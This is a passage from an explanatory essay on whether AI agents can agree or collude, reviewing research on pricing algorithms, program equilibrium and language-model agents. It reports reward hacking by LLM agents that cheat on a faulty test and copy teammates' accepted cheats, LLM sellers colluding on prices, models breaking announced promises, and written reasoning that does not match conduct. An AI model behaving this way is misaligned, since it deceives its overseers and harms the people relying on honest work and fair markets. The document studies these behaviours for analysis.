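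Agents can also come to behave alike because one copies another. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 language-model agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but its instructions forbade writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

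When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had passed. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

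Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and made one agent cheat in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The agents had not agreed to cheat, though an overseer might take this for a conspiracy. Each could pass the test by cheating whether or not anyone else did, so none had to rely on the others. A message from the cheater endorsing its method made almost no difference. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and without it, 54 of 84 did. If the agents had been accepting an invitation, we would expect the message to matter, as the invitation did for the three-year-olds in Gräfenhain and colleagues' experiment.

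Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows other agents how to cheat. Permission alone had a considerable effect. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 teammates who had an empty record and no such message. (Copies of one model may also act alike without seeing one another's work at all.)

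Tit for tat copies too, but its copying affects what the other agent earns and so gives that agent a reason to cooperate. The copying by Vaid's agents did not change how worthwhile cheating was for the teammate they copied. A researcher could distinguish the two kinds of copying by checking whether the copied agent would have behaved differently if nobody had copied it.

### Auditing one seller at a time

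Sellers caught in spurious collusion could have earned more by charging different prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that checks one seller's data for such missed gains, without knowing how its rivals make decisions. The paper considers a seller non-collusive if its prices are approximately the best response to the market it faces, including its rivals' prices.

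The audit measures *calibrated regret*. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most over all the rounds in which the seller charged that price. Calibrated regret is the total gain from these replacements, divided by the number of rounds:

max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is what the seller would have earned in that round by charging p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged. A seller passes if its regret approaches zero as T grows. A weaker measure, *best-in-hindsight regret*, compares the seller's earnings with those from charging a single price in every round.

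Suppose a seller with no costs has one potential customer a day for ten days, and prices are in whole dollars. The customer will pay up to $4 on the six quiet days and up to $10 on the four busy days. A rival always charges $10, and the customer buys from the cheaper seller, or chooses between them with equal probability if their prices match. The seller can tell which days are busy, and charges $4 on quiet days and $10 on busy ones.

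| | Quiet days | Busy days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller did | $24 | $20 | $44 |
| Best single price, $4 every day | $24 | $16 | $40 |
| Charging $9 whenever it charged $10 | $24 | $36 | $60 |

The seller passes the weaker test because no single price would have earned it more, but it fails the stronger one because its calibrated regret is (60 − 44)/10 = $1.60 a day. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an audit needs the stronger measure, since otherwise a seller could use what it knows about demand to hide its failure to compete.

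In practice, the auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 audit therefore required an algorithm to have some chance of choosing every price in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped this requirement. When there isn't enough data to tell how a price would have done, they use the highest regret consistent with the data. They also showed that one seller can manipulate a common type of learner into charging high prices while both pass the weaker test, even if neither has private information about demand.

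### Regret and agreement

A seller can fail the audit without having agreed to anything. Asker and colleagues' agents would fail at a price of 8.89, although they have no memory and are only missing a chance to earn more. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller who fails may not have colluded, but they argue that regulators can fairly require sellers to pass anyway, because good algorithms that pass already exist.

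The audit also cannot detect whether anything enforces the pattern. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far, an agent that cooperates with a cooperating partner has a calibrated regret of 2 per round, because defecting would have earned it 5 instead of 3. This calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, so the regret is the same whether the partner would have responded to a defection by defecting forever or by continuing to cooperate. It is also the same for all 64 pairings of policies that remember only one round and keep cooperating with each other.

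Passing the audit doesn't show that there is no agreement, either. The auditor may not know the seller's costs, and passes the seller if any plausible cost would make its regret low. Suppose the seller in the example traded only on busy days and the auditor accepted costs of up to $8. At a cost of $8, charging $10 and getting half the sales earns $1 a day on average, and so does undercutting at $9, so the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers. Their high prices failed the audit when the auditor's range of plausible costs was narrow and accurate, but passed when the range extended far enough above the true cost.

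Even an auditor who knew every cost would miss some agreements. If two manufacturers agree that their delivery robots will keep right, neither robot could do better by keeping left, so both have zero regret. The audit can detect an agreement only if following it means giving up an immediate gain.

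## How should an agent that has agreed respond when the other changes its policy?

Suppose you and a neighbour take turns driving each other to work. If he starts leaving without you, you will probably stop driving him. If he becomes so easy-going that he would keep driving you even if you never took your turn, he is still keeping to the arrangement, and you would be taking advantage of him if you stopped. If he buys a new coat, you carry on as before. People who have an agreement respond to some changes in each other and ignore others, so their responses can be evidence of an agreement even when smooth cooperation is not.

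An agent can respond to a change in its partner's policy in three ways. It can react to the partner's moves while keeping its own policy the same, as tit for tat does when it copies a defection. It can relearn, changing its policy because the partner's new behaviour has changed its rewards. Or it can respond to the partner's policy itself, before that policy has produced a different move. Policy responsiveness is the degree to which one agent's policy changes because the other's policy has changed. An agent that always plays tit for tat has no policy responsiveness, because it retaliates without changing its policy.

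### Replacing a tit-for-tat partner

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and one switches to always cooperating. Neither agent's moves change, so the other can't detect the switch from play. It could find out by defecting once and seeing whether its partner retaliates. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperating earns 59.15, only slightly less than the 60 it would have earned by always cooperating. Against grim trigger, it would lose at least 36. But an agent that has agreed to cooperate breaks the agreement by probing this way. It could instead read its partner's code, which would not break the agreement.

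If the experimenter replaces the partner with an agent that always defects, a fixed tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 19. An agent that is still learning also ends up defecting, but because it has learned to defect in every situation. The two look the same until the experimenter replaces the defector with an unconditional cooperator. Tit for tat then returns to cooperation after one round, while the learning agent keeps defecting. An agent that could read policies would have defected against the defector from the first round and earned 20.

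### A test of responsiveness

To measure policy responsiveness, an experimenter has to change one agent's policy directly and then examine the other's whole policy, including the parts that normal play never reaches. She starts with two copies of the same settled pair, leaves learning on in both, and changes the partner's policy in only one. The responsiveness of agent A is then

R = average over situations s of |P(A cooperates in s, partner changed) − P(A cooperates in s, partner unchanged)|

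If a tit-for-tat agent learns to defect in every situation, two of its four entries change, so R = 0.5. If A can read its partner's program, the experimenter compares what A does in each situation when it reads the new program with what it does when it reads the old one.

A high R is not enough to show an agreement, because an agent with no agreement could have a high R by responding to every change in its partner's policy. The response should also be *selective*, so R should be close to zero if the partner's new policy leads to the same behaviour as the old one in every situation. It should be *mutual*, so the result should hold when the experimenter changes A's policy and measures its partner's response. And it should be *directed at breaches*, so A should stop cooperating when its partner stops doing its part, but not when its partner merely becomes easier to exploit. The experimenter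 must first guess what each agent's part is, so the test can support or undermine the claim that a pair has a particular agreement, but it cannot reveal the terms.

A partner that always cooperates can help distinguish agents that have agreed from agents that only learn best responses. Agents of either kind will stop cooperating if the other turns into a defector, and have no reason to change if the other switches from tit for tat to grim trigger. But a best-response learner that discovers its partner always cooperates will defect in every round, because that earns 100 instead of 60, although its partner has done nothing wrong. A learner that rarely experiments may not discover this, and would then pass the test only because it doesn't know that defecting earns more, like the pricing agents that missed a 17.5% gain. The experimenter should therefore force the agent to defect a few times,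 so that it learns what defecting would earn, before she draws any conclusion. Someone who accepts Hume's account may be less worried by the objection, since a best-response learner facing tit for tat does refrain from defecting because of what the other will do.

### Raising the temptation

An agent that has agreed should also keep to the agreement in some cases where a best-responding learner would abandon it. To test this, the experimenter raises the payoff for defecting on a cooperator without changing the partner's policy.

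A small rise in the payoff for defecting against a cooperator tests an agent's commitment only if it makes leaving worthwhile. Against tit for tat, the most profitable way to cheat is to defect every other round, which earns more than steady cooperation once that payoff passes 5.85. If the experimenter raises it to 6, cheating earns 61.5 in total and cooperating still earns 60. A best-responding learner will eventually start to cheat for the extra 1.5, while an agent with any commitment to the arrangement should pass it up. Against grim trigger, leaving is worthwhile only if the payoff exceeds 41, so at 6 a best-responding learner would stay whether or not it had any commitment.

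An agent might also stay because it learns slowly. The experimenter can check by offering it the same choice of payoffs in a task without a partner. If slow learning isn't the reason, it should switch promptly. Or its designers may have given it a bonus for cooperating. The two tests are better at distinguishing this from a commitment when used together, because a bonus makes the agent cooperate a little more readily with everyone, whereas a commitment should hold at 6 while the partner keeps its side and lapse when the partner does not. Even a commitment shouldn't be expected to withstand every temptation, since people also break agreements when the temptation is large enough.

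### Pretrained policies that meet new partners

A firm that deploys pricing software chooses the software's starting policy and how quickly that policy adapts to a rival. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) treats this choice as a "meta-game". Each player picks a type of pretrained policy and a learning rate, and its payoff is what that combination earns in the market.

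In a toy example set in the prisoner's dilemma, one player starts with Pavlov and the other with tit for tat. In equilibrium, the Pavlov agent updates its policy, the tit-for-tat agent keeps its own, and the two cooperate. This is sensible because the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate, while Pavlov can be exploited. But only the Pavlov agent responds to the other, so the pair would fail the test for mutual response.

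For the main experiment, Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in 500 pairs, using the same kind of simulated market and 15 prices as the earlier studies. They sorted the policies by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they did against an opponent playing the best response to them. They then paired agents that had not trained together for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if sellers can change prices every 15 minutes.

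When both sellers had a cost of 1, the collusion index was about 0.7 in one equilibrium of the meta-game and about 0.5 in another. In earlier experiments, frozen agents had lost most of their collusion when paired with new partners, so relearning evidently restores much of it. Agents paired with their original training partners still colluded more, with an index above 0.8 and little or no further learning. The researchers found no evidence of credible threats in any pair of pretrained policies.

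Policies that an opponent could easily exploit did best with fast learning, which let them escape exploitation, while policies that already cooperated with a best-responding opponent did best with slow learning, which preserved that cooperation. The equilibrium shifted towards the second, more robust kind of policy when the agents initially expected little from collusion or had only 3,000 rounds. Low expectations also led to less collusion.

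Collusion also fell when both sellers had a cost of 0.8, because undercutting became more tempting even though there was more profit to share. This resembles a failure of the temptation test, but it is only a comparison between markets, because the researchers trained separate policies for each cost and did not raise the temptation for pairs that were already colluding. When one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the lower-cost seller did best by competing, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 0.76 with even more unequal costs, but they gave both sellers the same learning settings, and rivals choosing their own settings might choose different ones.

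Luo and colleagues also tested language models in a market with four prices and 50 rounds. The prompt for one version of GPT-5 mini included a record of earlier play against tit for tat and advice to predict the other seller's strategy and respond to it as well as possible. With some partners, this version brought prices back up after a long spell of competition by repeatedly charging a high price until the other seller followed. An agent trying to restore an agreement might do the same, but these partners were new to the model and it had agreed nothing with them, so its high prices looked more like an attempt to start an agreement than to restore one.

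### Learning that allows for the partner's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner as part of the scenery. It shifts its policy in whatever direction would raise its return if the partner stayed the same. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built agents that take into account how the partner is about to learn. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two policies, and V₁ is the first agent's return, then

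- an ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂);
- a learning-aware agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take next if it were an ordinary learner.

An agent can account for how its own policy affects what its partner learns. This adds a term to the agent's learning rule that multiplies how much its return depends on the partner's policy by how much it can change the direction of the partner's learning. The agent will then accept a policy that earns it less now if that policy leads the partner to learn to cooperate later.

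Foerster and colleagues tested learning-aware agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of learning-aware agents played tit for tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06. Pairs of ordinary learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98, close to the result of constant defection. When a learning-aware agent played an ordinary learner, the learning-aware agent got −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54.

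These agents had direct access to each other's parameters. The researchers also tested agents that had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, in a game where two players collect coins and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Agents with access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate.

A learning-aware agent responds to the other's policy and to where that policy is heading. But *COLA* (2022) repeats a criticism that such agents are "arrogant", because each assumes that it can shape a naive partner without adapting to being shaped itself. When two of them meet, each is wrong about the other. They may still arrive at tit for tat, but they lack the accurate picture of each other that parties to an agreement normally have.

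In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation without building in any such assumption. Their agents were neural networks that could see the whole history of a 100-round game. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies with random probabilities of cooperating, without being told which. The agents learned to work out their partner's policy during the game and respond to it.

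The explanation relies on extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionist cooperates just often enough to make cooperating the other player's best option, and keeps most of the gain. With the payoffs used so far, one such strategy earns 3.73 a round against a partner that always cooperates and leaves the partner 1.91, which is still better than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Weis and colleagues followed the process in stages:

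1. An agent that trained against many fixed policies learned to find the best response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second learned to extort the first, whose readiness to adapt made it an easy victim.
3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating during the game, and training then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

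Agents trained without the fixed policies ended up defecting. Agents also ended up defecting when they were told what kind of partner they had, because they no longer needed to learn how to infer it.

These results make it harder to distinguish reacting from relearning. The network's weights do not change during a game, so strictly speaking it follows a fixed policy, yet it adapts to its partner as a learner would. The results also show that responsiveness can have little to do with agreement. The agents cooperate because each can put pressure on the other, and an agent that has learned to find best responses will defect against a partner that cooperates unconditionally.

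### Programs that read each other

Telling Weis and colleagues' agents what they were facing made them defect. Information about the partner can instead lead agents to cooperate when each agent's action can depend on the other's policy. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit computer programs to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's code before it acts. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

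If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other defects and the player who changed gets at most 1 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium and says it gives a precise meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". He also proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, this includes some very unequal outcomes.

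The identical-program rule fails the test for selectiveness badly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two players who had not been in touch would be very unlikely to write the same text, so when such programs cooperate, their owners have probably coordinated.

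Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that look at what the other program will do and ignore how its code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise it defects. It is hard to see at first what two FairBots would do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

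1. Let c be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of c. The proof system can therefore establish that if c is provable, c is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that a system that can establish this about a statement can also prove the statement.
4. So there is a proof of c, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The result depends on which action needs the proof. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, both defect, by the same argument. Real programs cannot search forever, but versions of the cooperating programs that look only for proofs up to a sufficiently large length still cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) provides computer-checked proofs for programs with such a limit.

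Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot wasteful, because it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds a second requirement, which is a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table compares the three, using the name CliqueBot for the program that looks for an exact copy of itself:

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
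|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Copy with an added comment | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

Only FairBot's responses are both selective and directed at breaches. PrudentBot's designers see its third response as an improvement, which is reasonable in a game between strangers. A program that cooperates with everyone does not cooperate on the supposition that its opponent will too, so in Hume's sense there is no agreement to break. But if two parties have already agreed and one later becomes more trusting, that party is still doing its part, and a partner that responds by defecting has broken the agreement.

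*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, they form a chain of nested simulations that ends at each step with probability ε, so with ε = 0.1 the chain has ten steps on average. The last step cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat. With the payoffs used here, a program can't gain by cheating as long as ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 0.1, a program that always defects against it earns 1.4 on average, while one that cooperates earns 3.

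Programs of different designs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that the simulating program, FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another, but that none of them cooperates with CliqueBot.

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof, because one can always run a large neural network, even if it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why simulation becomes harder with three players. If the first program simulates the second and sees it defect, the second may have broken the arrangement, or it may be punishing the third for doing so. The first program needs to know who defected first in order to respond to the right one. Cooper and colleagues solve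 this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so each can simulate a whole history of play in step with the others.

### Partial views and language models

Most agents see less of each other than this. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a set of probabilities for which program the opponent is running. If the probabilities always identify the right program, the result is Tennenholtz's game. If they never vary, each program is in effect choosing an action in the ordinary game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

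A single number describing the other agent may be enough to support cooperation. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program observes only how similar its opponent is to itself, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that similarity signals can also induce cooperation between language models. But an agent that relies on such a signal may respond to any difference, even one that doesn't breach the agreement.

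Language models can also read and write the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. This result has limited relevance to agreement because always-cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger all count as cooperative on this test, so a model could score well without being able to tell them apart.

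In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds against each other. They did this ten times, and each time after the first they could read the opponent's previous program. The first programs relied most on inspecting the opponent's code during the game, while later ones did so much less and relied instead on the history of moves. Yet a model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The agents were still responding to each other's policies, but between games, when they rewrote their programs. Agents told to avoid deception and exploitation mostly built defences, while those told to deceive where it helped made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses.

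### How close is this to a joint commitment?

FairBot follows a rule much like a conditional promise, but two FairBots do not get stuck doing nothing. Their cooperation also has some of the interdependence that Gilbert describes, and comes closer to it than that of any pair of pricing agents. A single proof establishes that both will cooperate, so neither is bound before the other. If one becomes a defector, the other no longer has to do its part.

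However, the arrangement is too secure to be an agreement in her sense. Mike can agree to walk the dog and then stay in bed, but a program that was going to defect would never have obtained FairBot's cooperation. Raising the payoff for defecting on a cooperator makes no difference, because an agent that defects against FairBot still gets only 1. We therefore can't tell from its cooperation with FairBot whether the agent would resist a real temptation.

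FairBot also has no particular partner, since it cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. One could compare it to a shop's standing offer, which is open to everyone but leads to a separate agreement with each customer who accepts. On that reading, a player who knowingly submits a program that FairBot will cooperate with has accepted the offer. But the players, not their programs, express their willingness in this way, so any agreement would be between the players.

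The biggest difference from a joint commitment is that either player can submit a new program next time without asking the other, whereas Gilbert holds that the parties can cancel a joint commitment only together. Programmers could imitate this requirement by having each program accept a changed version of the other only if its own owner has signed a release for the change. A player could still switch to a defecting program without a release, but that would break the arrangement rather than cancel it.

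## What do the words of language-model agents add?

A Q-learning agent has no way to offer a price rise before making one. The pricing agents in most experiments so far therefore could not express willingness, give notice or ask for release. Agents built on language models can do all of this in writing, and two of them can end an exchange with the word "agreed". People sometimes say "agreed" without meaning it, and game theorists have worked out when a listener has reason to believe such a statement.

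### Talk that binds no one

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, study messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify or enforce. Unlike programs that read each other's code, agents that exchange such messages learn only what the other chose to write. The messages can still matter, because the listener may act on them. Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a statement about what the speaker will do:

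- It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.
- It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

If Susan and Roberto want to eat together and Susan names a restaurant, her statement has both properties, so Roberto can safely go there. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither. A speaker who means to defect gets 5 instead of 1 if the listener believes the promise and cooperates, and a speaker whose promise is believed still does better by defecting.

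Listeners can always consistently ignore everything they hear, in which case speakers may as well babble. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when people share a language, because listeners normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models share a language too, so in principle they can also start from what the words mean.

### An agreement that tells you nothing

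The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that two players can agree on an equilibrium and still learn nothing about what the other will do. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his example, Artemis and Calliope each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

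Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and the best outcome for both. Suppose they agree on it. If Artemis means to hunt stag, she wants Calliope to do so too, because she gets 9 instead of 0. But if she means to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she gets 8 instead of 7. She would say "agreed" in either case, so Calliope learns from the word only what Artemis would like *her* to do. Calliope needs to be at least seven-eighths sure that Artemis will hunt stag before it is worth the risk of doing so herself, and the agreement gives her no reason to be any surer.

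Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this on people at the University of Manchester. One of their games had the hunters' structure. In the other, the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by lying. When both players had announced the better but riskier choice, more than 96% of choices in the second game matched the announcement, compared with fewer than half in the hunters' game. Pairs in the hunters' game still reached the best outcome more often with announcements (18.5% of the time) than without them (5.5%).

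Joseph Farrell replied to Aumann that the order matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if players choose a move first and a message afterwards. If they choose the move after talking, it is much less clear that the talk is empty, since it may decide their choice.

An invitation to collude has the same weakness as the hunters' agreement. Suppose one seller proposes that both follow grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95. A proposer who plans to defect throughout earns 24 if the other accepts and follows the rule, and 20 if the other defects too, so a cheat would make the same proposal. (Farrell and Rabin note that this changes if the punishment for cheating is sufficiently worse than ordinary competition, because a cheat would then prefer not to be believed.)

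But the listener risks far less than Calliope does. If the proposer is sincere, following grim trigger earns the listener 60 and always defecting earns 24. If the proposer is insincere, they earn 19 and 20. Accepting is therefore worthwhile if the listener thinks there is more than a 2.7% chance that the proposer is sincere. So in the repeated game, words don't have to carry much information about sincerity. They may be more useful for agreeing on which of the many cooperative patterns to follow, which pricing agents without words had to find by trial and error.

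### High prices without a message

Language models can also reach high prices without talking to each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and was instructed to maximize long-run profit. It was not told to avoid undercutting, or that its rival was a program. After each period it wrote down plans and insights and read them before setting its next price, but its rival never saw them.

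Prices settled above the competitive level within 300 periods, whereas Q-learning agents had needed hundreds of thousands. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated that the agent should protect profitability than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The results also held with the newer GPT-5.2. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the same effect of wording with DeepSeek-V3.1, but a weaker tendency to collude. In that study, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price with the profitability wording, compared with 29% with the other.

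In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the agents instead of the wording. Their sellers used the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the instructions made them patient or impatient by setting the period over which they were to maximize profit.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
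| One with less access to the rival's past prices | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% |
| Patient agent and a frozen Q-learning agent | 2% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three, four or five patient agents | 36%, 11%, 3% |

Most of this is what we would expect if the agents avoid undercutting each other because of what they stand to lose. An impatient seller loses little from a price war, and one that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when to retaliate. The difference in model size hardly mattered, apparently because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues suggest that collusion failed with Q-learning rivals because those rivals could not interpret the language models' pricing as a signal. If so, a high price can invite a rival to collude only if the rival treats it as an invitation.

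### What an agent writes to itself

The notes written by Fish and colleagues' agents seem to record why an agent kept its price up, which a lookup table cannot do. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price.

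This is good evidence that the words affect what the agents do. An agent that keeps its price up after writing that a cut could start a price war comes closer to Hume's rowers than a Q-learning agent does, because its restraint depends on an explicit expectation about its rival. But fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars, so the experiment shows the effect of such a sentence when it is present, not how much of the usual price it explains. The notes were also private, so two agents that each write "avoid a price war" resemble the students who each know that the instructor will be late before anyone has announced it.

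Other notes are poor guides to what happens in the market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four sellers shared a market with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. In 4 of the 20 runs where every seller used the same Gemini model, the price stuck at 3.00, so high that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. DeepSeek agents ended up near the competitive price in half their runs and well above it in most of the others, and described both outcomes as tacit collusion. A regulator searching the notes for that phrase would have found it even in markets where the sellers had undercut each other cent by cent down to the competitive level.

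The agents' talk of cooperation was not accompanied by much enforcement either. Words such as "cooperate" and "coordinate" appeared in about half of the Gemini and Claude agents' entries, but after the first 30 periods these agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about a fifth of the time.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models' written reasoning with their pricing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive, generally wrote that it was cooperating when it priced cooperatively, but it was among the worst at identifying what its prices responded to. GPT-5 was the best at this and also kept prices high. The six open models never used cooperative language, although one, Mistral 7B, earned somewhat more than the competitive profit. (The test of cooperative pricing was crude because it counted a price as cooperative if it was above the rival's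 last one, so two sellers that both held the monopoly price would have counted as neutral.) An agent's notes can therefore support a claim about its intention only after someone has checked that the particular model's notes match its conduct.

### Promises in repeated games

When the other party can read an agent's words, the agent can break a promise as well as disappoint an expectation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models what they and the other players had announced, then asked them to choose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, and a person told that she has "announced" a contribution she never chose has little reason to feel bound by it.

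The same group's later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement of its own choosing, and then acted. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 62% of its announcements in a game where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost, but none of its 1,000 announcements in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. GPT-5.2 broke 15% in the effort game and 97% in a game where diners split the bill equally and are tempted to order expensive food.

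Farrell and Rabin's distinction helps explain the contrast. An agent that plans little effort gains nothing by persuading the others to work harder, so it has no reason to lie, whereas a diner who plans to order the expensive dish gains if the others order the cheap one. Where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in their private plans, so these agents had chosen their move before they spoke. By Farrell's point about timing, Aumann's argument is strongest in this case, although the experiment encouraged it by asking for a plan first.

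An agent can break its announcement without betraying anyone. Agents based on Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of their announcements in the dining game by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left all of them better off. If everybody does this every time, the announcements are closer to babbling than to lying. In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Although the agents in such a group share a language, they don't share an understanding of what it means to announce something, and without one it is doubtful that an announcement could commit them *jointly*.

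An agent can also be uncooperative without breaking its word. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a group. Without communication, Qwen contributed nothing and Grok very little. Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, whereas Grok defected openly and rarely deceived anyone. A scale that measures only cooperation would put the two models close together, even though only Qwen's partners could complain of broken promises.

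### Making a contract and then performing it

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an agreement in the everyday sense. A customer agent and a supplier agent negotiate a written catering contract, then carry it out over several weeks with nothing to enforce it automatically. During those weeks, ingredient prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

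To judge the result, the researchers translate the contract into a constraint C on what happens, such as a payment by week two or a minimum delivery. A pair of policies complies with the contract if

P(C is satisfied when both follow their policies) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small allowance for bad luck. This solves a problem that the tests on pricing agents could not. An experimenter no longer has to guess what each agent's part is, because the parties have written it down, and she can distinguish a supplier that cheats from one whose delivery was lost. Compliance in this sense is not the same as agreement, however, since two agents that had never met could satisfy the constraint by accident.

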